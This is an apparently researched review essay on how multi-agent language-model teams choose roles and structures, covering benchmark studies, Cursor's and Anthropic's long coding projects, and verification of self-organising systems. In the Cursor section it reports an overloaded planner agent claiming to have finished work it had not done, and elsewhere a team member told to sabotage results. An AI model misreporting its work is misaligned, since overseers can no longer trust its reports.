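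*ExRole* (2026) derives roles from records of what teams did earlier. On two benchmarks of multi-step questions, these roles worked better than no roles, handwritten roles or random roles. They also worked better than the same learned roles in shuffled order, so the benefit did not come merely from more detailed instructions. However, ExRole also trains parts of the model separately for each role, so a prompt alone might achieve less.

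### An agent's neighbours

An agent that knows its neighbours can replace a partner that fails. Picard and colleagues mention a group of surveillance drones that choose a new leader when the current one runs short of computing power or loses communication. In *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), language-model agents first answer a question independently and then estimate, without an outside judge, how much each peer's answer contributes. The system uses these estimates to send the better contributors' answers to the others.

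A team may not defer to its expert even when it knows who the expert is. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four models discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one task, teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and one agent had the official reasons for the correct ranking. The teams' error was 79 per cent higher than the expert's when nobody knew who the expert was, and 82 per cent higher when everyone knew. The other agents tended to propose compromises instead of deferring. Larger teams did worse relative to the expert. However, the tendency to compromise also limited the damage from a member instructed to sabotage the result.

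The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is using expertise, not identifying it. Their results on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning are less clear. Teams averaged 60.8 per cent without being told who the expert was, and 68.0 per cent when told which agent had the most expertise for each question. A team that always adopted a correct answer if any member had one would have averaged 73.9 per cent, so naming the expert closed slightly more than half of the gap to that score. These teams included newer and stronger models than the ranking teams, which may have helped them use the information. But real systems rarely have advance information about which agent is best for a particular question.

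### The whole structure

An agent that knows the whole structure can notice gaps it could not see from its own neighbourhood, such as a freight yard with nobody assigned to it, and can propose several changes that only work together.

*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a member can use such a view. After practice problems, one of three models reads records of the team's discussions and results and rewrites the team's strategy. The strategy sets the roles, the phases of discussion, who takes part in each phase and what the others learn from it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash concluded that the team was losing good arguments while reaching consensus. It created the role of final auditor and gave it to an agent that had been good at recovering such arguments, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, although the records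 did not show which model was which.

The mathematics team learned its strategies from only 15 problems. It averaged 66.7 per cent on five benchmarks in mathematics and physics, compared with 48.8 for its strongest member. When that member worked through the same structure alone, with about the same computation, it reached 58.7. This is better evidence than the robot soccer experiment for Hübner and colleagues' view that members can help to improve their organisation, because all nine designers in that experiment were outside experts. The strategies were fixed before the tests began, so the result shows the value of studying the organisation between tasks, but not the value of knowing it during a task.

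### The cost of a larger picture

Suppose each delivery robot tells others directly whenever its role changes. In a fleet of ten, a robot sends three messages to inform three neighbours, or nine to inform every other robot. In a fleet of 100 where each robot changes its role once, informing three neighbours takes 300 messages in total, and informing every other robot takes 9,900. A shared file avoids most of these messages, but every robot then depends on the file and on having read the latest version.

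The more of the organisation an agent keeps track of, the more likely it is that some of its information is out of date. Suppose each robot changes its role about once every ten hours, at random times, and a robot's information is an hour old. The probability that at least one entry is wrong is 1 − e<sup>−0.3</sup>, or 26 per cent, for a list of three neighbours, and 1 − e<sup>−0.9</sup>, or 59 per cent, for a list of all nine colleagues. Many of these errors are harmless, because a robot rarely needs to know the role of a colleague across town. Swarms have a similar problem when marks in the environment outlast the conditions that produced them. For example, robots may keep following the trail to a bridge that has closed.

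Reasoning about the structure also takes effort. Abbas and colleagues note that changing a designed organisation requires at least some highly intelligent and communicative agents that can negotiate the change. A language-model agent has to process the description of its organisation along with the task, even when most of that description is irrelevant. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists conflicts between inconsistent information and communication overhead among the drawbacks of such teams.

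These costs are a reason to give agents different amounts of knowledge. A carrier may need to know only its role and a few partners, while whoever proposes a new structure needs to know the whole existing one.

### Four protocols that show agents different things

Dochkina's *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (March 2026) is the largest experiment on what language-model agents should see before they choose their roles. It covers about 25,000 task runs, eight models, eight coordination protocols and teams of 4 to 256 agents. A coordination protocol sets who acts when, what each agent sees and who decides the roles. Four of the eight protocols are most relevant to this question.

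| Protocol | What guides an agent | Who decides its role | Quality in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent's plan | The coordinator | 0.640 |
| Sequential | The finished work of the agents before it | The agent | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | What the other agents intend to do | The agent | 0.510 |
| Shared | Roles that agents took in the past | The agent | 0.503 |

Agents in the shared protocol know some of their organisation's history, but it may not apply to the present task. In the broadcast protocol, they know about the present task, but other agents may change their decisions. Only the sequential protocol lets an agent see what others have actually done.

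In a later test with 16 agents and multi-phase tasks, the sequential protocol scored 0.875, 14 per cent higher than the coordinator's 0.767. The agents in the sequential protocol ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The protocol scored 0.829 with DeepSeek v3.2 and 0.800 with GLM-5.

Language models judged all the results, and Dochkina acknowledges that these judges may be biased towards long answers. The judge also changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 between series of experiments, so the rise from 0.724 to 0.875 does not show that the protocol improved. All the tasks were synthetic.

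The agents made extensive use of their freedom to choose. Sixteen of them used 115 different names for their roles over ten tasks, although a new name does not necessarily mean a new job. Agents could also sit out a task. In one sequential experiment, 38 of the 60 agents that contributed nothing had chosen to withdraw, whereas the coordinator had excluded all 60 of the agents that were idle under it.

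### Recovery and harder tasks

Dochkina tested recovery with 32 agents that could all communicate with each other. She removed random agents, removed a "hub" agent, or gave a quarter of the agents a different model. Quality recovered within one iteration each time.

The hub test is weaker than it sounds, because if every agent is linked to every other, they all have the same number of links and none is a hub in that sense. The paper's resilience ranking compares designs other than the four protocols in the table. The best design, which scored 0.959, assigned subtasks to agents according to skill profiles that developed over time. The tests therefore do not show that choosing roles or reading finished work makes a team recover faster.

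Dochkina gave 1,800 tasks at four levels of complexity to teams of 32 or 64 agents that ran on GPT-4.1-mini. Quality was 0.986, 0.992, 0.948 and 0.614 from the easiest level to the hardest, which consisted of adversarial tasks. The average depth of the hierarchy that the agents formed, measured as the longest chain of agents that depended on each other, was 1.22, 1.06, 1.30 and 1.56. Agents thus formed the deepest hierarchies for the hardest tasks, but it is unclear whether this helped, because there were no teams that had to stay flat for comparison.

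### Can two models establish a threshold?

Dochkina also compared free choice of roles with fixed roles in teams of eight agents.

| Model | Fixed roles | Free choice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.574 | 0.594 | +3.5% |
| GLM-5 | 0.574 | 0.519 | −9.6% |

She concludes that self-organisation works only if a model is capable enough to assess its own competence, reason through many steps and follow instructions precisely.

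Comparing two models can show that the effect of free choice differs between them, but it can't establish a capability threshold. The same results would fit a gradual change with capability, or a difference in training largely unrelated to capability. The two models scored the same with fixed roles, so GLM-5 was not generally weaker on these tasks. When 16 agents chose their roles in the sequential protocol, GLM-5 scored 0.579 on adversarial tasks, close to Claude's 0.594. GLM-5's difficulty with free choice may therefore depend on how much its agents can see when they choose.

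The evidence about self-assessment is inconsistent as well. Claude's agents voluntarily abstained 8.6 per cent of the time and GLM-5's only 0.8 per cent, which Dochkina treats as a sign that Claude judges its limits better. But elsewhere in the paper, she says that models below the threshold abstain too often.

Other studies differ on how model capability matters. In *Tool-RoCo* (2025), a benchmark of cooperation between robots controlled by language models, small models seldom asked others for help. Larger models did better but rarely released agents they no longer needed. By contrast, the message routing in *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems* helped weak models most. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes code together with proofs of its correctness, splitting a goal among agents worked better with Gemini 3, while a single agent working step by step did better with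 GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. All of these models were strong, so overall capability alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether strictly enforced roles help some models more than others. The study used three models and up to 1,600 mathematics problems, with the analysis fixed in advance. It found no statistically reliable difference, but only one pair of models had enough data to detect an effect of plausible size.

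A proper test of the threshold would first rank many models by an independent measure of capability, ideally including several sizes of the same model. It would then check whether free choice goes from harmful to helpful at a particular level of capability.

### Autonomy or better information

Dochkina advises giving agents a mission, a protocol and a capable model, but no roles. This advice rests largely on the sequential protocol's lead over the coordinator. But unlike agents under the coordinator, those in the sequential protocol choose their own roles and also read their predecessors' finished work first. Either difference could explain the lead.

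The pilot suggests that information matters more than the freedom to choose roles. Agents choose their own roles in the sequential, broadcast and shared protocols, yet quality ranges from 0.503 to 0.724. Two of these three did worse than the coordinator, so autonomy without good information seems to be a disadvantage. Free choice gained Claude's teams only 0.020 in the comparison that varied the choice of roles most directly, while the sequential protocol led the coordinator by 0.108 in the later test. The tasks and team sizes may differ between these two results, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Dochkina also emphasises information when she explains the result, comparing the protocol to a sports draft in which each team knows all the previous picks.

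Reading earlier work does not always help. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, on competition mathematics, independent attempts followed by a majority vote beat attempts that could draw on earlier ones, for all three models tested. Every attempt here aims at the same complete answer, so an early mistake can mislead later ones. Agents working on different parts of a task have more reason to know what is already done. Consistent with this, *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that running the steps of a task in parallel saved time, but accuracy fell noticeably under the most aggressive setting.

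Yang and colleagues' study is a useful model for separating the two explanations. They deleted the role instructions from teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer, but kept the order of agents, the communication links, what each agent could see and the number of model calls. Accuracy on the first submitted answer did not fall. The study does not test Dochkina's kind of autonomy, because nobody asked the agents to invent new roles, and they largely stopped dividing the work.

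In the same study, teams without roles recovered from a wrong first answer more often than teams with roles. This was apparently because the reviewer in teams with roles often withheld approval, so those teams submitted fewer answers and received less feedback. When the researchers kept the roles but forced one model's teams to submit in every cycle, the recovery rate rose from 19.8 to 61.3 per cent. Role instructions can thus change who decides when to submit, and an experiment on autonomy would have to keep this the same for all teams.

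A suitable experiment could use one model to run eight agents that take turns in a fixed order. Just before each turn, either the agent about to act or a coordinator would choose that agent's role. The agent and the coordinator would have the same information.

| Who chooses the next role | Sees only the task | Also sees earlier agents' roles | Also sees their finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next agent | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
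| A coordinator | Condition 4 | Condition 5 | Condition 6 |

The agent doing the work would see the same material as whoever chose its role. Every team would have the same budget, including one model call per turn for choosing a role. Adding irrelevant text to the shorter prompts could make all prompts equally long. The tasks should have answers that a program can check, so the result does not depend on a judge's preferences.

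If autonomy explains Dochkina's result, condition 3 should clearly beat condition 6. If information explains it, they should score about the same, and both should beat the conditions that hide finished work. The middle column (conditions 2 and 5) would test the value of organisational awareness alone. If those conditions achieved most of the gain, agents would mainly need to know who had taken which role, and could do without the much longer record of what each had done.

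## How complexity and scale affect the choice

An arrangement that suits a few agents may not suit thousands, and writers disagree about what should change as a system grows. Abbas and colleagues recommend combining self-organisation and emergence for "very complex" systems, meaning large, open and distributed ones in changing surroundings. Dignum and colleagues object to emergence because it is unpredictable, and argue that a designed organisation does better wherever agents need to coordinate their actions towards a goal.

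Neither recommendation comes with an experiment. The argument for design relies on an analogy with human organisations, where designed structures have supposedly proved better than those that grow naturally. Abbas and colleagues also weaken their own advice earlier in the same overview, where they call organisation-centred design better suited to very large systems such as smart electricity grids. They also cite a list by Corkill and colleagues of conditions that make a designed organisation important. The list starts with a large number of agents and also includes long-running or repetitive work, shared resources, specialised agents and little spare capacity.

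Both recommendations could apply to the same system. For example, a delivery service with 5,000 robots from twenty firms is large and open, but it also has to deliver urgent medicine on time. Choosing a structure for it requires knowing what makes it complex.

### Four meanings of "complexity"

A system may be complex simply because it has many agents. Suppose 1,000 robots work under 100 supervisors, the supervisors under ten managers, and the managers under one director. A message from any robot can reach any other in at most six steps. With 10,000 robots and one more level of management, it takes at most eight, so a large number of agents does not by itself rule out a hierarchy. But if each robot sends one message an hour to a robot picked at random, about 90 per cent of the messages pass through the director, which is 900 an hour in the smaller fleet and 9,000 in the larger one. If robots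 send only 1 per cent of their messages outside their own branch, the director handles 10 an hour in the smaller fleet and 100 in the larger one.

How well a hierarchy copes with numbers therefore depends on how much the parts of the work depend on each other. Dependence also limits how much extra agents can help. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and the rest divides evenly among n agents, a team is at most

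1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as one agent. With s at 5 per cent, sixteen agents can be 9.1 times as fast. With s at 50 per cent, they can be only 1.9 times as fast, and the time they spend coordinating may make them slower than one agent.

Hidden information is a different difficulty. If any robot that reaches a bridge can see that it has closed, a larger fleet will find out sooner and only needs a way to pass on the news. But if the only signs are a rising river and a few late parcels in different districts, one agent has to receive all the reports to work out what is happening.

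Finally, agents may have conflicting interests. If the robots belong to rival firms, a central dispatcher may achieve little, because a firm can ignore its orders or lie about how much its robots can carry.

A system can be complex in one of these ways and simple in the others. Five thousand robots, each of which serves a different street, are nearly independent despite their number, while three robots carrying a piano downstairs depend on each other at every step.

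### Hierarchies, teams, federations and markets

Horling and Lesser survey nine forms of agent organisation and combinations of them. Four of the forms match the four kinds of complexity fairly well.

A hierarchy divides a problem and passes the parts down, which suits large numbers of agents and the many problems that divide naturally. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that clear authority reduces the indecision and oscillation that can occur among equals. But a failure near the top can cut off a whole branch, and a busy superior delays everyone below.

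The members of a team share one goal and keep adjusting to each other. Together they can handle problems too large for any one member, such as moving a piano, but they have to communicate more.

In a federation, agents deal with each other through an intermediary that knows what each of them can do. A robot with a frozen parcel can ask the intermediary which robot has a freezer. The intermediary can also translate between robots from different manufacturers. Agents can join and leave without all the others having to keep track. But the intermediary can become a bottleneck, because so many requests pass through it.

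A market allocates work through prices, so it can function even when agents have conflicting interests. Suppose three firms could deliver a parcel at a cost of 4, 6 and 9 euros, and the lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid. If all three bid their true costs, the cheapest firm wins and receives 6 euros. It would still receive 6 if it bid 5, and it would lose the job if it bid 7. But if the two cheapest firms collude and one withdraws, the price rises to 9. The drawbacks of markets that Horling and Lesser list include collusion and how complex allocation can become. For example, if firms can bid on any combination of 20 parcels, there are more than a million possible combinations.

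Each form thus handles one difficulty but creates another, so the survey finds no single best form and advises designers to consider the system's goals, resources and surroundings. The 5,000 robots might use a market between firms, a hierarchy within each firm and small teams for heavy loads. Such a compound organisation has the benefits of several forms but can also have their drawbacks, and it needs more sophisticated agents. The advice resembles contingency theory's view of firms, but it does not specify which features of a task matter most.

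### Five structures on six benchmarks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single language-model agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the members debate each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct contact between members.

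The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025, in 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Best reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 (decentralised) |
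| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 (decentralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2 | 50.6 | 51.1 (hybrid) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting puzzles) | 56.8 | 28.2 | 34.6 (hybrid) |

Centralised teams had the largest relative gain, 80.8 per cent, on finance. Independent agents had the largest loss, 70.0 per cent, on PlanCraft, where their success rate was only 17.0 per cent. Across all six benchmarks, decentralised teams averaged 47.7 per cent, single agents 46.6, centralised teams 46.3, hybrid teams 45.2 and independent agents 37.0. The small differences on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench mean little, because each model attempted only 20 tasks from each benchmark.

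Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, based on how sequential and difficult it is. Finance-Agent and PlanCraft had nearly equal scores (0.407 and 0.419), but the same centralised structure almost doubled the success rate on Finance-Agent and halved it on PlanCraft.

Records of the work show why. In finance, one agent could study news and regulation, another official filings, and a third the effects on a company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to explore these sources one after another and covered none of them in depth. In PlanCraft, a single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and completing the crafting. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory (which everyone could already see) to another, and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's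 work was necessary, and the team spent much of its effort on messages.

A single measure of complexity is therefore a poor basis for choosing a structure. It matters more whether the subtasks can proceed separately.

### How far errors spread

Kim and colleagues used the tokens in each run to estimate "error amplification", a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams, which doesn't mean that they gave 17 or 4 times as many wrong answers. The difference suggests that an orchestrator prevents most mistakes from spreading, but the 17.2 is hard to interpret because the independent agents did not coordinate and, by the paper's own count, had no coordination failures.

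The researchers put the amplification in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents failed an average of 63.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 53.4 per cent for single agents, a ratio of 1.18. Centralised teams failed 53.7 per cent, so an orchestrator seems to have removed the disadvantage of working in parallel without making the team more reliable than one agent.

### A ceiling at 45 per cent?

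Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. Some effect of this kind is likely, because the better a single agent is, the less room a team has to improve on it. If one agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a team can raise that rate by at most 10 percentage points but could lower it by as much as 90.

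The exact threshold is much less certain. In the researchers' fitted equation, the effect of adding agents depends on

0.040 − 0.236P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to about 45 per cent. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if 0.236 is exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

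The 0.236 term is no longer significant in a stricter analysis that accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks. That analysis still shows that tasks on which single agents do well tend to have high success rates in general. This isn't evidence of a ceiling, although the researchers say the ceiling survives the analysis. Better evidence is that the threshold fitted 94 per cent of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. WorkBench is an exception, because decentralised teams did better there even though single agents already succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time.

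The full equation picked the best structure in 87 per cent of the cases held back for testing, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. These cases came from the same six benchmarks, so the equation may do worse on a new kind of task. It also predicted success rates only slightly better than a simple version that used the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents. The simple version accounted for 36.0 per cent of the variation and the full one for 37.3 per cent.

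### Whether the teams had the same computation

Kim and colleagues kept the models, prompts and tools the same across structures. They also say they matched computation, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but their other figures conflict with this. Single agents and centralised teams had almost equal success rates, but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens.

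The comparison holds the model constant but probably not the amount of computation. If the groups of agents used more, some of their gain in finance may come from the extra computation. Their loss on PlanCraft would also be harder to attribute to a tight budget, which is part of the study's explanation.

The cost of communication also rises quickly with team size. The researchers estimate the number of reasoning turns for n agents as

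2.72 × (n + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>,

so going from three agents to six multiplies the turns by 2.9. They warn that each agent has too little left for its own reasoning beyond three or four agents. Yet when they varied team size directly on one small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, seven agents did best. The formula also comes from averages for the five structures, so it mixes the effect of having more agents with that of organising them differently.

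*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports an efficient team size of about eight agents for building web applications, the size at which each agent used the fewest tokens. Low token use per agent does not show that the application was better or that the team finished sooner, so eight is not a general recommendation for team size.

### Separating the team from the protocol

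Kim and colleagues' structures differ both in who communicates with whom and in how the team combines its answers. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (July 2026) treats these as separate choices. Its definition of an organisation, described earlier, does not include the protocol for combining members' work, so an organisation can use any of six protocols, such as voting, debate or planning.

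The best-controlled test kept the roles, models and coordination the same and changed only which member had the label "accountable". In voting and debate, the program ignores this label, so any difference in score must be due to chance. With only ten questions per run, the scores of these identical teams typically differed by about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In another protocol, LLM-Blender, the agent labelled accountable writes the final answer. When that label moved from the chair to the critic, the average score on multi-step questions rose from 0.34 to 0.42, with a gain in each of three repeats. Accountability mattered here because the two agents ran on different language models, so moving the label changed which model wrote the answer. The model that did better alone was not reliably the better choice for writing the final answer.

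Chance variation also weakens the study's conclusion that organisation is "a real, independent lever". On school mathematics, three preset organisations scored 0.50 to 0.70 with voting and 0.70 to 0.90 with debate. A gap of 0.20 is two questions out of ten, hardly more than the gap between identical teams.

Debate makes about three times as many model calls as voting, so comparisons between the protocols do not hold computation constant. Even so, no protocol clearly beat the strongest single model on any of the five benchmarks. The researchers also trained a program to choose a protocol for each task. In a simulation that assumed different tasks favour different protocols, it earned an average reward of 0.708, compared with 0.669 for the best fixed protocol. They tested it on only 18 to 20 real tasks at a time, which is enough to show that it runs but not that it chooses well.

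### Locks and flat teams in two coding projects

The experiments above involve small teams and fairly short tasks. In early 2026, two companies described much longer projects. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used hundreds of agents at a time to build a web browser. According to Fortune (2026), Cursor presented the project as one of the first complex software projects that AI had kept going for a week without human guidance. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 16 agents wrote a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions a processor can run.

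Both projects tried a flat structure with locks, which stop two agents from claiming the same task. Lin, an engineer at Cursor, reported in January that this failed (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*; date from Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). In February, Carlini described a flat team that mostly worked (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*).

| | Cursor's flat team | Anthropic's flat team |
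|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | About 20 | 16 |
| What a lock covered | The file that coordinated everyone | One task |
| What prevented double claims | Agents had to take and release the lock correctly | The version-control program git forced the second agent to choose another task |
| Where the tasks came from | Agents chose their own parts of an open-ended project | Mostly failing tests |

Cursor's agents kept locks too long, forgot to release them or changed the shared file without one, and twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three. Waiting for locks can limit a group in this way. Suppose each agent needs the shared file for 5 minutes and then works alone for 10. The group can start only one task every 5 minutes, however many agents it has, which is as much as three agents could do without waiting. Giving each task its own lock avoids this limit, because agents then block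 each other only when they want the same task.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had changed the file since it was read. This removed much of the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project. Carlini's agents also tended to pick the "next most obvious" problem. This did less harm in his project, probably because the next failing test was usually worth fixing.

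### How Cursor arrived at a hierarchy

Lin's later and fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the structures that Cursor tried next. First, a planner wrote a plan, an executor distributed the work to worker agents, and a judge decided whether to continue. This made one agent responsible for the result, but the slowest worker held up the others, and the plan could not adapt to new problems. Cursor then combined planning and execution in one agent. With so many jobs, that agent paused at random, did work itself and claimed to have finished when it had not.

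In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code and sends a report to the planner that requested the task. Workers do not communicate with each other and have no information about the larger system. The root planner has no information about which workers take its tasks. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 changes to the code per hour.

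Cursor centralised responsibility for the goal but not every decision. It removed an "integrator" that checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it, and left the workers to resolve conflicts themselves. It also dropped the requirement that the code be completely correct after every change, because one small mistake had stopped the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. Lin reports that the error rate then stayed small and steady, and suggests a final pass to clean up the code before release.

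Lin says the system resembles a human software team and calls this "emergent behavior" because nobody had trained the models to work that way. But Cursor's engineers designed the planner and worker roles after several failed attempts, so the basic structure was not emergent in the sense used here. At most, the tree of subplanners was emergent, because nobody specified its shape in advance.

### Dividing the task differently

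Anthropic's flat team got stuck when it reached the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test or a different small program. The kernel was a single large task, so all 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the agents' own compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so an agent could narrow its search. Each agent could now look for different bugs in different files without an orchestrator. Some dependence remained because certain pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed another method to find these pairs.

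Cursor had a similar experience in a later run, when the browser's code was split into many self-contained parts. The agents spent far less time waiting for code to compile, and the system got through several times as much work. When agents get in each other's way, dividing the task differently can therefore be an alternative to changing the organisation.

Both projects produced substantial software. The compiler has 100,000 lines and cost just under 20,000 dollars. It can build a working Linux kernel, although it relies on GCC for one step on some processors. The compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed (Willison, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). Cursor had not intended its browser for outside use and expected the code to have flaws.

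Neither report is a controlled comparison of flat and hierarchical teams. Cursor changed its models and prompts along with its team structure, moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Carlini ran the final project on Claude Opus 4.6 but did not repeat it with an orchestrator and the same budget. He also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code, so the team had roles assigned from outside even though it had no hierarchy.

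With that caution, Cursor's experience supports Dignum and colleagues' view for large groups with a single goal. The flat team failed with about 20 agents, whereas the hierarchy worked with hundreds. But the workers' freedom to resolve their own conflicts was also important, so a designed hierarchy can leave room for local adjustment. The results are much weaker evidence about the open systems that Abbas and colleagues have in mind. In both projects, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments, one operator controlled all the agents, and none of them had rival interests or came from outside. Twenty firms sharing a delivery network would still have to agree on who may give orders to whom, or use a market instead.

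## Whether a changing organisation can be kept predictable

A hospital that relies on the delivery robots for urgent medicine needs to know what they will do both now and after they next change roles. Picard and colleagues describe a spectrum from systems that can be fully checked to systems that can fully adapt. If designers fix the organisation in a specification, they can check whether the system behaves as specified, but they can't foresee every change it will need. If the agents adapt freely, the group can respond to conditions that nobody foresaw, but it may never stop changing. Between these extremes, designers can check part of a system, or all of it under certain assumptions.

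### What someone can check

| What to check | What this requires | Example with the delivery robots |
|---|---|---|
| Every permitted structure | A specification that limits the possible structures | Every version of the file that the rules allow has a carrier for the hospital |
| Each change | A way to stop a change before it takes effect | A program blocks any edit that leaves the hospital without a carrier |
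| Convergence | A model of how the agents' changes affect each other | After a depot closes, the robots stop swapping districts within an hour |
| Observed behaviour | Measurements or simulations | Last month, 98 per cent of medicine arrived on time |

The checks in the top two rows are possible with explicit reorganisation because the structure is described in a form that a program can read. Designers of systems that self-organise by local rules often have to rely on the checks in the bottom two rows.

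Convergence is easy to prove if every change must improve the same score. If the score runs from 0 to 1 and each change must raise it by at least 0.05, the group can change at most 20 times. Most self-organising groups have no shared score. One agent's improvement can make things worse for its neighbours, which is how oscillation starts. A group that does converge may still settle on a poor arrangement.

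### Limits within which agents organise themselves

Picard and colleagues suggest setting boundaries for a self-organising group with a specification. It could contain regimented constraints, which agents cannot violate, and enforced constraints, which they may violate to explore new arrangements. For example, the robots' software could make it impossible for the last carrier to leave the hospital's district, but let a robot leave any other district and penalise it for doing so. Only the regimented constraint supports a guarantee, but the enforced one lets the group find out if the rule is a bad one.

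*Controlling self-organising software applications with archetypes* describes a way to build such limits into the agents. Every agent receives a copy of the same architectural template and interprets it while the system runs. The agents decide how to connect, but any system they form meets the template's constraints by construction. The paper reports a test of a prototype on a distributed data-mediation application.

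Noël and Zambonelli (2015) point out in *Methodological Guidelines for Engineering Self-organization and Emergence* that, even without a template, designers limit what can emerge when they decide what the agents are and what each can do. In their example, robots search an unknown area for victims, each of whom needs several robots. The designers can specify what a robot perceives and whom it can contact. But they can't easily translate "explore efficiently as a group" into instructions for one robot, since no robot knows the area or can communicate across all of it. Such limits therefore work only for requirements that designers can state in terms of individual agents.

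Another combination is to let an organisation emerge and then write it down for reuse, which also makes it possible to check. Once the delivery company has recorded that three robots work south of the river, it can see whether any robot covers the hospital before it uses that arrangement again. However, the record may leave out the conditions that made the arrangement work. If three robots were enough only because it was August, for example, the record may not show that.

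### Organic computing

A supervisor can also leave the agents alone until something goes wrong. This idea is central to organic computing, which Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, describe as an initiative to make technical systems more robust through self-adaptation and self-organisation. Richter, Mnif and colleagues (2006), in *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing*, argue that designers of large, changing networks cannot plan the components' behaviour for every situation. Their architecture therefore lets the components organise themselves while an observer monitors the system and a controller can intervene when unexpected behaviour emerges.

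In the delivery service, an observer could measure how long robots wait at the narrow bridge. While the average is below ten minutes, the controller lets the robots form their own convoys. When it rises above ten minutes, the controller sends some of them to the ford. The company can predict roughly how long robots will wait, but not which convoys they will form.

*Constraining self-organisation through corridors of correct behaviour* (Nafz, Seebach and colleagues, 2011) defines the range of acceptable behaviour precisely enough for proofs. It does this with an invariant, a logical condition that is true in every acceptable state and false in all others. In the paper's example, agents process goods and pass them on, as in a factory. The invariant requires, among other things, that each agent has every capability its roles call for, and that if an agent's role is to pass goods to a second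 agent, the second has a role that accepts goods from the first. If an agent loses a capability it needs, the invariant becomes false and the system searches for a new allocation of roles.

The search may use genetic algorithms or machine learning, which sometimes return invalid results. A short program called a result checker therefore tests each proposed allocation and blocks it if it violates the invariant. Developers prove that the checker is correct, which is much easier than proving that the search algorithm is correct. Fischer, Nafz and colleagues call this verified result checking.

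This kind of checking can be decentralised. In one version, each agent has its own observer and controller, and agents near a fault form a coalition to restore the invariant while the others keep working.

### What formal verification has shown

Nafz and colleagues require the following of the mechanism that changes the organisation:

□(¬INV → ◇(INV ∨ Θ)).

Here □ means "always" and ◇ means "now or at some later time". Whenever the invariant INV is false, it must eventually become true again, unless Θ holds. Θ describes when the system may fail to recover, for example when too few spare machines are left.

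The proof has two parts. Developers first prove that the working part of the system has the desired properties if the mechanism meets this requirement. Separately, they use the result checker to prove that the mechanism does meet it. They can later replace the search algorithm without repeating the first proof.

How much this guarantees depends on Θ. If Θ means only that the algorithm found no solution, an algorithm that never finds one meets the requirement. If Θ is never true, recovery must always succeed, which can't be guaranteed in a factory with a limited number of machines. The checker ensures that the system never installs an invalid allocation, but not that the search finds a valid one.

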